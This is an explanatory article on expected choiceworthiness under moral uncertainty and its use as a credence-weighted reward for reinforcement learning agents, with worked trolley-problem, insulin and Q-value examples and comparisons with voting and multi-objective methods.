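# Expected choiceworthiness as a reward for reinforcement learning agents: adding up the rewards of several moral theories

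## Background: moral uncertainty and reinforcement learning

An action's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its ratings under several moral theories, each weighted by how likely that theory seems to be true. Philosophers proposed that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should choose the action with the highest total. Because the total is a single number, it can also serve as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

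### Moral uncertainty

In an example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Alice can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, but she may still not know whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her uncertainty is moral, so more evidence about whether bed nets work wouldn't resolve it.

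MacAskill and his co-authors think that most of us should be in Alice's position on many questions. Ethics is hard, and equally intelligent and well-read people disagree about it. People also overrate their own reliability. In psychological research, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. This evidence is indirect, since there is no agreed way to check answers to ethical questions, but people who are overconfident nearly everywhere else are probably overconfident about ethics too.

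Most of the examples in this field contrast utilitarianism with deontology. According to utilitarian theories, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. According to deontological theories, loosely speaking, whether an act is right depends on whether it follows certain rules. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives the example of a lie that would save a life. A utilitarian might tell it, while a deontologist with a rule against lying might tell the truth and accept the death.

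The standard test case is the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, with five workmen on it, to another, with one. She thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The numbers are the same, but most people recoil at framing the man. Foot argued that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help. In a later variant, a man stands on a footbridge above the track, and pushing him off would stop the train. Most people think it would be wrong to push him,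 the New Statesman (2025) reports, although this too would trade one life for five.

Ecoffet and Lehman use a version of the trolley problem in which the agent stands near a switch. The trolley will hit the people on the main track unless the agent throws the switch, which diverts it to a side track where it hits one bystander. A utilitarian counts the harms and throws the switch whenever more than one person is on the main track. A deontologist who distinguishes causing harm from failing to prevent it leaves the switch alone.

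### Credence and choiceworthiness

Someone unsure which of these views is right can express that uncertainty by giving each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences of all the theories under consideration add up to 1.

*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. A higher number means a more choiceworthy option. With five people on the main track, Ecoffet and Lehman's utilitarian theory gives −1 to throwing the switch and −5 to doing nothing, subtracting one point for each person harmed. Their deontological theory counts only the harm that the agent causes, so throwing the switch gets −1 and doing nothing gets 0. Choiceworthiness therefore need not measure good consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it can also reflect considerations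 about who is acting, which standard consequentialist theories leave out.

To *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, one multiplies the value each theory assigns to an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the largest sum. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has a single vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a human named Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If Susan splits it among all three, Greg ends up at 99% of full health and each chimpanzee at 50%. She finds it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare.

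| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare equals human welfare (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

(MacAskill's table has 0 in the second column for giving everything to Greg. By his description of the case, curing Greg is worth 100 on either view. The same option wins with either number.) Splitting the drug has the highest expected choiceworthiness, although it is not the best option on either view. It is nearly the best on both, and Susan avoids the risk of a serious wrong.

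The calculation works only because the numbers represent more than a ranking. A *merely ordinal* theory only ranks the options, so any other numbers in the same order represent it equally well. If both of Susan's views were ordinal, we could represent the first with 100, 1 and 0 instead of 100, 99 and 0, and the second with 100, 101 and 200. Both rankings stay the same, but splitting the drug now scores 51 and each alternative scores 100, so splitting goes from the best option to the worst. With ordinal theories, the rule's answer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

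A *cardinal* theory also specifies the relative sizes of the gaps between options. MacAskill and colleagues call such theories interval-scale. The usual comparison is with temperature, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but agree on the ratio between any two temperature differences. The unit of each cardinal theory is therefore arbitrary. The choice of unit makes no difference within one theory, but it strongly affects the result when two theories are added together. One of the central disputes about the rule is whether different moral theories share a unit at all.

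Theologians were already debating how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and Jesuits defended more permissive standards. Philosophers took the question up again late in the twentieth century, often in connection with abortion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates sustained attention to it from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). The encyclopedia lists Lockhart among the defenders of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, though his main principle was to do whatever one is most confident is permissible. As Brian Weatherson explains in his review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Lockhart added maximizing expected rightness as an amendment for cases where rightness has degrees. MacAskill's 2014 thesis defended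 the rule directly, on the ground that one should treat moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord remarked that many people already took the rule as the default, and set out to supply the positive argument it lacked. Their 2020 book with Bykvist applies the rule when the theories are cardinal, their units are comparable, and the credences are well defined, and offers other methods for other cases.

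### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its own decisions. *Markov Decision Processes* (Albrecht and Herrmann, 2024) describes this process as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define it by five components:

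- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which attaches a number to each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which expresses how much the agent prefers early reward to late reward.

Some writers let the reward depend on the next state too, but averaging over the possible next states turns that version back into the simpler one. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, however the agent got there. A moral theory on which past promises matter therefore fits the model only if the state includes a record of them.

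A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from now on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first one adds 8.1 to the total. Course slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2020) call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", because it considers only the immediate reward, and say it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. Part of the reason for discounting is technical, because an undiscounted sum may be infinite in a task that never ends. The choice of γ also has moral implications. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that it affects how much priority the present has over the future, and that different moral theories may call for different discounting. They set γ to 1 in their experiments, which is safe because the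 tasks are short and always end.

A policy is good if it brings a high return on average. To compare individual actions, one needs the *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

In an invented example, a hospital robot has medicine to deliver. Its three states are the front desk, the ward and the end of the task, after which there is no more reward. At the desk, it can hand the medicine to the receptionist, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the task, or set off for the ward, which gives a reward of −1. If it sets off, it reaches the ward with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 its battery fails and the task ends. In the ward, it can give the medicine to a nurse for a reward of 10 or leave it on a shelf for a reward of 2, and either action ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

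It is easiest to start at the end and work back. In the ward nothing follows either action, so the Q-values are just the rewards, 10 for the nurse and 2 for the shelf. At the desk, the receptionist is worth 4. The value of setting off depends on what the robot will do later. If its policy is to find the nurse, then

Q(desk, set off) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.2

and setting off is better than the receptionist. If its policy is to use the shelf, the same action is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.44, and the robot would do better to stay at the desk. A Q-value therefore belongs to an action together with a policy. The discount factor can reverse the decision too. At γ = 0.5 the trip to the nurse is worth only 3, less than the receptionist's 4, and the two options tie at γ = 0.625.

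This calculation used the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. Abel and colleagues note that the agent may not know the reward function either. It has to improve its estimates of the Q-values by acting and seeing what happens. One way to do this is temporal difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one.

### How the two ideas met

The philosophical rule and the learning framework describe choices at different scales. An option in MacAskill's thesis can include the act, the motive behind it and everything that results, while a reinforcement learning agent chooses one small step at a time. In Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley world, a simple grid of squares, the agent has to be standing on the switch by the time the trolley reaches the fork, so turning the trolley may take several moves, most of which have no moral significance in themselves.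 The agent receives the choiceworthiness reward at the end, and the Q-values of the earlier moves come to reflect it.

Machine ethics, the study of how to get machines to behave ethically, came to reinforcement learning fairly late. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that earlier reviews tended to leave out reinforcement learning agents because work on them had only recently begun to grow. In the papers they reviewed, researchers changed the reward function more often than any other part of the learning system.

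The steps that led to a reward built from several moral theories are few:

- In 2015 Stuart Armstrong considered an agent that weights each candidate ethical utility function by the probability that it is the true one, as Abel and colleagues report.
- In 2016 Abel and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a general framework for ethical decisions, and tried it on two toy dilemmas.
- In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should make machines uncertain about morality. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, which seems a little hard on Armstrong, and add that it came without concrete algorithms or experiments.
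- In 2021 Ecoffet and Lehman put a choiceworthiness function for each theory in the place of the usual reward, noted that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize their credence-weighted sum, and trained agents in small trolley worlds. Because they doubted that utilitarianism and deontology share a scale, the agents in their main experiments used two voting methods in place of the sum.

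## The credence-weighted reward defined

### The formula

In place of the usual reward function, Ecoffet and Lehman give each moral theory i a function W_i(s, a, s′), the choiceworthiness, according to that theory, of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Each theory also has a fixed credence C_i. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, the designer trains the agent on a single reward made from all of them:

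R(s, a, s′) = Σ C_i W_i(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the theories. The conference slides by Ecoffet and Lehman have an agent with 80% credence in utilitarianism and 20% in deontology, which does nothing while a trolley hits five people. Utilitarianism gives this −5 and deontology gives it 0, so the reward is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4.

If exactly one of the theories is true, and C_i is the probability that it is theory i, then R is the expected value of the true choiceworthiness. A designer could also draw one theory at random before each training episode, with probabilities equal to the credences, and reward the agent by that theory alone. If the agent's policy can't depend on which theory was drawn, its average reward is R, and its best policy is the same as if it were trained on R directly.

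Each function W_i must give a value for every action in every state, so someone has to fill in the gaps of a theory that doesn't cover some situations. W_i must also be cardinal. For this, Ecoffet and Lehman rely on the result that if preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, a cardinal utility function represents them.

The credences may come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people with a stake in the system. If they are the designer's, R is a hedge between the theories the designer is unsure about. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), which states the rule for single actions, instead treats a theory's credence as a proxy for the share of people who endorse it. A credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism then means that a fifth of the population are utilitarians, and R is a compromise between people. Given the same credences,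 the agent learns the same policy in both cases, but an argument for hedging one's own doubts doesn't automatically justify a compromise among people who have no doubts.

The sum can include any number of theories. Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, reuse Ecoffet and Lehman's code and add justice as a third theory. They also add penalties D that depend on who gets hurt, such as someone crossing the road legally, and write the reward as Σ C_i [W_i + Σ D_n]. As printed, the penalties are not indexed by theory. Since the credences sum to 1, the penalties would then count in full even if the agent had no credence in justice, the only theory the paper assigns them to. Presumably D is meant to differ between theories, in which case it is part of W_i and the formula is the original one.

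### The classic trolley problem

Suppose X people are on the main track and one person is on the side track, and the agent has credence p in utilitarianism and 1 − p in deontology.

| | Utilitarianism (credence p) | Deontology (credence 1 − p) | Credence-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 | −pX |

Throwing the switch has a reward of −1 whatever the credences are, because both theories give it −1. The agent therefore throws the switch when pX is greater than 1. With five people on the main track, it needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.2. The threshold is 0.1 with ten people and 0.5 with two. With only one person on the main track, utilitarianism scores both choices equally, so the agent doesn't throw the switch if it has any credence in deontology.

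pX is the number of people on the main track multiplied by the probability that letting them be hit counts against the agent. Comparing pX with 1 assumes that one harm caused by the agent weighs as much in deontology as one harm of any kind does in utilitarianism. Neither theory includes this assumption, and a version of deontology that gave −10 to switching would rank the options the same way but change the threshold.

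### From whole options to single steps

Throwing the switch takes several moves in the gridworld, so a reinforcement learning agent's policy is the closest thing it has to a philosopher's option. MacAskill and colleagues let options be plans of action as well as acts, and a policy is a plan that covers every state. The choiceworthiness of a policy according to theory i is then the expected total of W_i over an episode.

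This translation assumes that the value of a whole course of action is the sum of the values of its steps. Ecoffet and Lehman make this assumption when they treat how an ethical theory orders actions and their immediate outcomes as its main feature. Some values, such as fairness, don't fit the assumption well. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warn that a single reward may be difficult or impossible to design when the outcome has to be fair to several people. For example, a care robot that ought to divide its day equally between two patients can fail to do so without doing anything unfair in any one minute. Designers can sometimes get around this by keeping a running record of the robot's time in the state and scoring it at the end of the day.

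A theory's zero point makes no difference to a choice between whole options, but it can matter when the agent collects rewards over several steps. With γ at 0.5, the hospital robot described earlier preferred handing the medicine to the receptionist (worth 4) to setting off for the ward (worth 3). If 5 is added to every reward, the receptionist is worth 9 and the trip is worth −1 + 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 15 = 10. The robot now sets off, because it can collect the extra 5 twice on the longer route. Shifting a theory's zero point is harmless only if every policy collects the shift equally often.

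A dilemma about stolen insulin shows another effect of the steps. In the version in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin, and his next delivery is two hours away. For each hour he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. If he takes insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission, both survive with probability 0.6, exactly one dies with probability 0.3, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death valued at −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5. Waiting one hour has an expected utility of −6, and waiting both hours has −8.4, because Hal survives until the delivery with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

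Kolker and colleagues resolve the dilemma by a different method, but their numbers can also serve for the credence-weighted reward. Let us add an invented deontological theory that gives −1 to theft and 0 to waiting, and set the credence in utilitarianism at 0.3. The answer now depends on what the credences multiply:

| What the credences multiply | Wait | Take the insulin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
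| Expected rewards of the next hour only | −1.8 | −2.2 | Wait |
| Q-values over both hours | −2.52 | −2.2 | Take it |
| One vote per theory for its best option | 0.7 | 0.3 | Wait |

(Waiting for an hour and then taking the insulin comes to −2.68, so it is never the best plan here.)

An agent that looked only at the next hour would miss the danger in the second hour. The vote doesn't account for the stakes. The choice makes a difference of 3.4 points under utilitarianism and 1 point under deontology, but a vote for waiting counts the same whatever the margin.

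Training on R has the effect of the middle row. The designer weights only the immediate rewards, and the learning algorithm adds up the later ones. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = Σ C_i Q_i(s, a)

where Q is the Q-value for the combined reward R and Q_i counts only theory i's reward. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It requires every Q_i to use the same discount factor and to refer to the same policy. Ecoffet and Lehman accordingly define Q_i for the compromise policy that the agent really follows. It measures how well the agent's future conduct will score on theory i, which may be much worse than the score of an agent devoted to that theory.

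Adding up separate Q-values predates its use in ethics. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide an agent into subagents, each with its own reward function. The subagents report a Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. They argue that this has advantages over designs in which the subagents only recommend actions. A recommendation alone leaves out how much better the recommended action is, which the vote in the insulin case also left out.

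### Neighbouring rules

Several other rules also turn credences into a decision, and it is easy to confuse them with this one. In the classic trolley problem, with a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, they give these answers:

| Rule | Two people on the main track | Five people on the main track |
|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted reward | Do nothing | Switch |
| Follow the most credible theory | Do nothing | Do nothing |
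| Draw a theory at random by credence | Switch with probability 0.3 | Switch with probability 0.3 |
| One vote per theory, weighted by credence | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Only the credence-weighted reward makes the answer depend on how many people are on the track.

Under the rule that MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Theory, an agent follows the theory in which it has the most credence. This rule ignores the stakes, and its verdict can depend on how one counts theories. In one of their cases, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, so the rule favours killing. Then she learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories, and she gives each of them 30%. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so the rule favours not killing, although both versions of utilitarianism still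 recommend it. The credence-weighted reward doesn't have this problem, because 0.3W + 0.3W equals 0.6W if the two versions agree about the case.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed a repair, discussed by MacAskill and colleagues, that counts two theories as one if we are certain that they will never disagree about what to do. But real theories have many variants that disagree in some rare case, so they still count as separate theories. Somebody with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism (the view that benefits to the worse off matter more) would have to follow utilitarianism, even where all 98 versions disagree with it.

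**Voting.** One could instead pick the option most likely to be permissible, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Option. If each theory has one best option, this is a vote weighted by credence. It gives sensible answers in both of the last two cases, but it still ignores the size of the stakes.

Votes can also vary in strength. In the general scheme on Ecoffet and Lehman's slides, each theory has a number V_i(s, a) for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Σ C_i V_i(s, a). If V_i is Q_i, this is the credence-weighted reward again. The voting methods they prefer get V_i either from a limited voting budget for each theory or by dividing Q_i by its typical spread. They want a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. They would still use the credence-weighted sum to merge all theories that share a scale into one "virtual"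 theory before holding the vote.

The random draw described above determined the agent's reward during training. Under the random dictator rule, the draw instead determines which theory controls the agent, and the results are quite different. Ecoffet and Lehman give a case in which one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0. Random dictator never picks the middle action, because neither theory scores it highest. With equal credences, the weighted sum is 99 for the middle action and 50 for each of the others.

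They also worry about a button that would shut down the internet forever, which a theory with 0.1% credence favours. If the agent draws a new theory to follow at each step, the chance that it has pressed the button after 1,000 steps is about 63%. Two other theories, with credences of 39.9% and 60%, give pressing the button values of −1,000 and −10,000. Under the credence-weighted sum, the agent would press it only if the 0.1% theory gave that action a value of at least about 6.5 million. This is much stronger protection, but it depends on the limits placed on the values a theory may assign.

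Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even the delegates of high-credence theories a reason to compromise.

Instead of using credences, Kolker and colleagues have the people who approve the system rank the theories, with ties allowed. They distrust scoring harms with single numbers because if an injury is worth −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. Credences don't answer this objection, which is about the numbers inside W_i.

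**Multi-objective reinforcement learning** is the approach most similar to the credence-weighted reward, because it can use the same formula. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir whose operators want to produce electricity, supply farmers with water and prevent floods. A designer can give each goal its own reward and train the agent on a weighted sum. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that any non-negative weights that sum to 1 yield an ordinary decision process with an optimal policy, and credences are weights of this kind. The credence-weighted reward fits what *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the "known weights" scenario, in which the designer has the weights before learning begins. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes that a weighted sum gains nothing over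 a single reward function.

The weights have different meanings, however. Electricity, irrigation and flood safety all matter, and the weights express how much of one the operators would give up for another. Credences express doubt about which theory is true, and Ecoffet and Lehman remark that only one of the ethical reward functions may turn out to be the real one. If an argument convinced us that utilitarianism is true, we should set the weight of deontology to zero, but no discovery about floods would make it reasonable for the operators to give irrigation no weight.

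A weight in the reservoir problem both converts units and expresses importance. If the engineers start to measure power in kilowatts instead of megawatts, they divide its weight by a thousand and the policy stays the same. A credence can't be rescaled this way, because it has to match a degree of belief. Any conversion between moral theories must therefore happen inside the functions W_i, before the credences are applied.

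Hayes and colleagues criticize single rewards for hiding why an agent rejected an alternative, and this applies to both uses. Total values can show that the alternative was worth, for example, 3.451 less, but not why. This is a good reason to learn each Q_i separately, even though the policy is the same. In the insulin case, the separate values show that theft scores much better than waiting under utilitarianism (−5 against −8.4) and slightly worse under deontology (−1 against 0).

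### The experimental set-up

Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents in four small gridworlds. One is the classic trolley problem. The others add a large man the agent can push onto the track, a guard it has to lie to before it can push the man, or a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. At each step, the agent moves up, down, left or right. It observes what is on each square, the number X and the current credences. During training, X takes random values between 1 and 10, including fractions. The credences also change at random from episode to episode, so that one trained agent can handle any division of belief.

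The neural networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, depending on the voting method. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, which took less than a day on one ordinary processor. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran each agent once for every combination of 300 divisions of credence and 300 values of X, and mapped the outcomes of these 90,000 episodes. The decision boundary is the line on the map where the outcome changes.

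In such simple worlds, one can work out the right answer by hand. For the credence-weighted reward in the classic problem, the boundary should be the curve pX = 1, and the agent should throw the switch on about 74% of the map. If a method ignores the number of people on the track, its boundary is a straight line at one credence, which is easy to see. One clear failure of this kind also proves that a method can fail.

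The maps are much weaker evidence that a method is reliable. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, reasoning that the plots are qualitative, and they chose the training settings somewhat arbitrarily. All 90,000 points on a map therefore come from the same trained agent, so they can't show how much a second training run would differ. When training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman looked through the 20 maps saved during the run and chose the one they thought best represented the equilibrium. A ragged edge on a map may therefore result from a flaw in the rule or from chance during training.

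Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent on the credence-weighted reward only in the classic problem, to compare two scales for deontology. Its predicted behavior in the other three worlds comes from arithmetic, not from their experiments. The gridworld programs also supply the moral facts, namely who was harmed and whether the agent caused it. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that outside a gridworld, somebody would first have to build classifiers that recognize bodily harm, emotional reactions and broken laws or norms.

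## The argument for adding up rewards, premise by premise

A designer can train an agent on the credence-weighted reward whether or not the rule behind it is right. The case that it is right comes from philosophy and decision theory, and different writers have supplied different parts of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. An agent should treat moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts.
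2. The theories, and the ranking that combines them, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the combined ranking respects unanimous agreement among the theories.
3. The agent should be neutral about risk across theories.
4. Value adds up over time as a single reward.

A philosopher who compares whole options can do without the premise about time, but a reinforcement learning agent can't.

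### Moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts

Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, and his doctor thinks them equally likely. For each illness there is a drug that cures it but kills anyone who has the other. A milder drug almost completely cures both. The doctor should give the milder drug, although she knows it isn't the best one for her patient. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord compare this case with a version of Susan's in which the doctor doesn't know whether chimpanzee welfare counts. Splitting the vial looks right in that case for the same reason.

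Their general argument is that people can be unsure about many kinds of proposition (necessary or contingent, biological or not), and the kind never seems to affect which theory of choice applies, so an exception for morality would be arbitrary. Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty about facts, so they take its moral counterpart, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, as the default.

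The main objection is that moral truths are necessary. There may be a 30% chance of rain, but utilitarianism is either true in all circumstances or false in all of them, so it seems wrong to speak of a 30% chance that it is true. MacAskill and Ord reply that the same holds for mathematics. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should give a credence of 0.1 to its being a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that wins $10 if it is. These credences seem sensible, but they break the rules of standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth. The example therefore shows that we need some account of choice under this kind of uncertainty, and makes the usual account look natural, but doesn't establish that it is correct.

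Another of their arguments avoids this difficulty. A diner is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make a creature a person, and she may have no idea which. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to do a lot of work to find out which kind she had before she could decide what to order.

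Brian Weatherson objects that the rule is a bad guide to self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful, but he won't enjoy it. He thinks it unlikely, though possible, that seeing beauty is good for him anyway, and by stipulation the visit has no downside. Weatherson sees no mistake in going straight home. MacAskill and Ord answer that a dull hour in a gallery is itself a downside. They think that if Bob had two equally long routes home, he should take the one that passes great buildings he hasn't seen. They also describe a man who is fairly sure that only pleasure matters to his well-being. A machine could give him a slightly more pleasant but fictional life, without real friends or achievements. Plugging in seems too risky, even if he is right about pleasure. Weatherson may not share these intuitions, so I would put less weight on these cases than on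 the example of the diner.

Another objection is that the rule is too demanding. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries who don't give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Since everyone agrees that giving is permissible, any credence in Singer's view might seem enough to require it. MacAskill and Ord reply that a person who doubts Singer should also give some credence to the view that she has most reason to spend the money on herself and her family, so the answer depends on the stakes. They estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400. They think it would still be wrong not to pay this for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. On these rough figures, a 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to require giving, but a credence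 below 1% may not be.

Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the premise. They think people ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, however unsure they are which theory that is. Even if this is right for people, a designer can't follow it, because nobody knows which reward function matches the true theory.

### Whose values go into the sum

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, accepts the analogy with factual uncertainty. But ordinary decision theory weighs options by how much the agent wants them, while the expected choiceworthiness rule uses the value each moral theory assigns them. The two are equivalent only for an agent who cares only about morality.

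In Makins's example, a lottery winner can give the money to a malaria charity or to relatives. An impartial theory, with credence 0.4, gives the charity 1,000 and the relatives 10. A theory of special obligations to family, with credence 0.6, gives the charity 40 and the relatives 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. Makins would replace each theory's number with d(A | T), which is how strongly the agent would want option A on the supposition that theory T is true, and maximize

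Σ C_i d(A | T_i)

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose that if the impartial theory were true, the winner would want to give to the charity with strength 50 and to the relatives with strength 40. If the family theory were true, the strengths would be 40 for the charity and 60 for the relatives. The charity now scores 44 and the relatives 52, so the relatives get the money.

Makins traces three well-known faults of the rule to the way it assigns values to options. The rule can't handle theories that give no numbers, it needs a unit that different theories share, and it lets a theory with very large numbers outweigh the rest. Using the agent's desires as the values is supposed to avoid all three. The Ten Commandments give no numbers, but I can imagine that they are binding and ask myself how much I would then want to lie. My desires all belong to one person, so they have one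 scale. And I don't have to care more about a theory because its numbers are larger.

Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused, because a supposition is the standpoint from which one evaluates things, not part of what one evaluates. Makins answers with Bradley's own example of someone who finds a trip to the beach desirable if the day is sunny but not if it is rainy, which looks like such a comparison.

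In a reinforcement learning agent, the proposal would change what goes into each reward function and leave the sum as it is. It is harder to decide whose desires to use. A new agent has no desires until somebody gives it a reward, so they would have to be the designer's or the users'. Makins writes about instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to one's ends, which doesn't require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree. That is reasonable in a theory of rational choice, but it would also allow a designer to build a reward in which the moral theories hardly count.

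### Why the combination is a weighted sum

Treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike supports the rule only if expected utility theory is the right theory for facts. Its defenders usually don't start with numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, one can take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this for preferences between prospects, which are outcomes or gambles on outcomes. They used four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate with apples, bananas and chocolate:

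- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
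- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

A ranking of prospects obeys all four if and only if some utility function has a higher expected value for whichever of two prospects the agent prefers. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

John Harsanyi applied this result to groups in 1955. In the version that Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives, each member's ranking obeys the axioms, the group's ranking obeys them too, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's value for a prospect p must then be

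V(p) = c + Σ w_i V_i(p)

where V_i(p) is member i's expected utility, and c and the weights w_i are constants. With moral theories in place of members, this has the form of the credence-weighted sum.

The combined ranking places two prospects level whenever every theory does, so its value for a prospect can depend only on the theories' values. Suppose one theory values prospect A at 4 and prospect B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 2. They value a fair coin flip between A and B at 2 and 1 respectively. The combined ranking satisfies the same axioms, so its value for the flip must be halfway between its values for A and B. Only a weighted sum of the theories' values, plus a constant, behaves this way for all prospects and all coins, fair or biased.

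The indifference condition allows a weight to be zero or negative. To make every weight positive, we must also require the combination to rank one option above another whenever at least one theory rates it higher and no theory rates it lower. Pitis also notes that the theorem assumes a single set of probabilities for the facts. This assumption is harmless if the credences express doubt between theories, since utilitarianism, for example, doesn't predict whether a trolley's brakes will hold. It is restrictive if the credences stand for groups of people, who disagree about facts as well as values.

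The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but they need not be credences. An agent could instead weight each theory by the square of its credence in that theory. In the classic trolley problem, with five people on the main track and a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, the weights would be 0.09 for utilitarianism and 0.49 for the other theory. Throwing the switch would score −0.58 and doing nothing −0.45, so this agent would do nothing. An agent that uses credences as weights would throw the switch, which scores −1, while doing nothing scores −1.5. At these credences, both agents obey all the axioms and respect unanimity.

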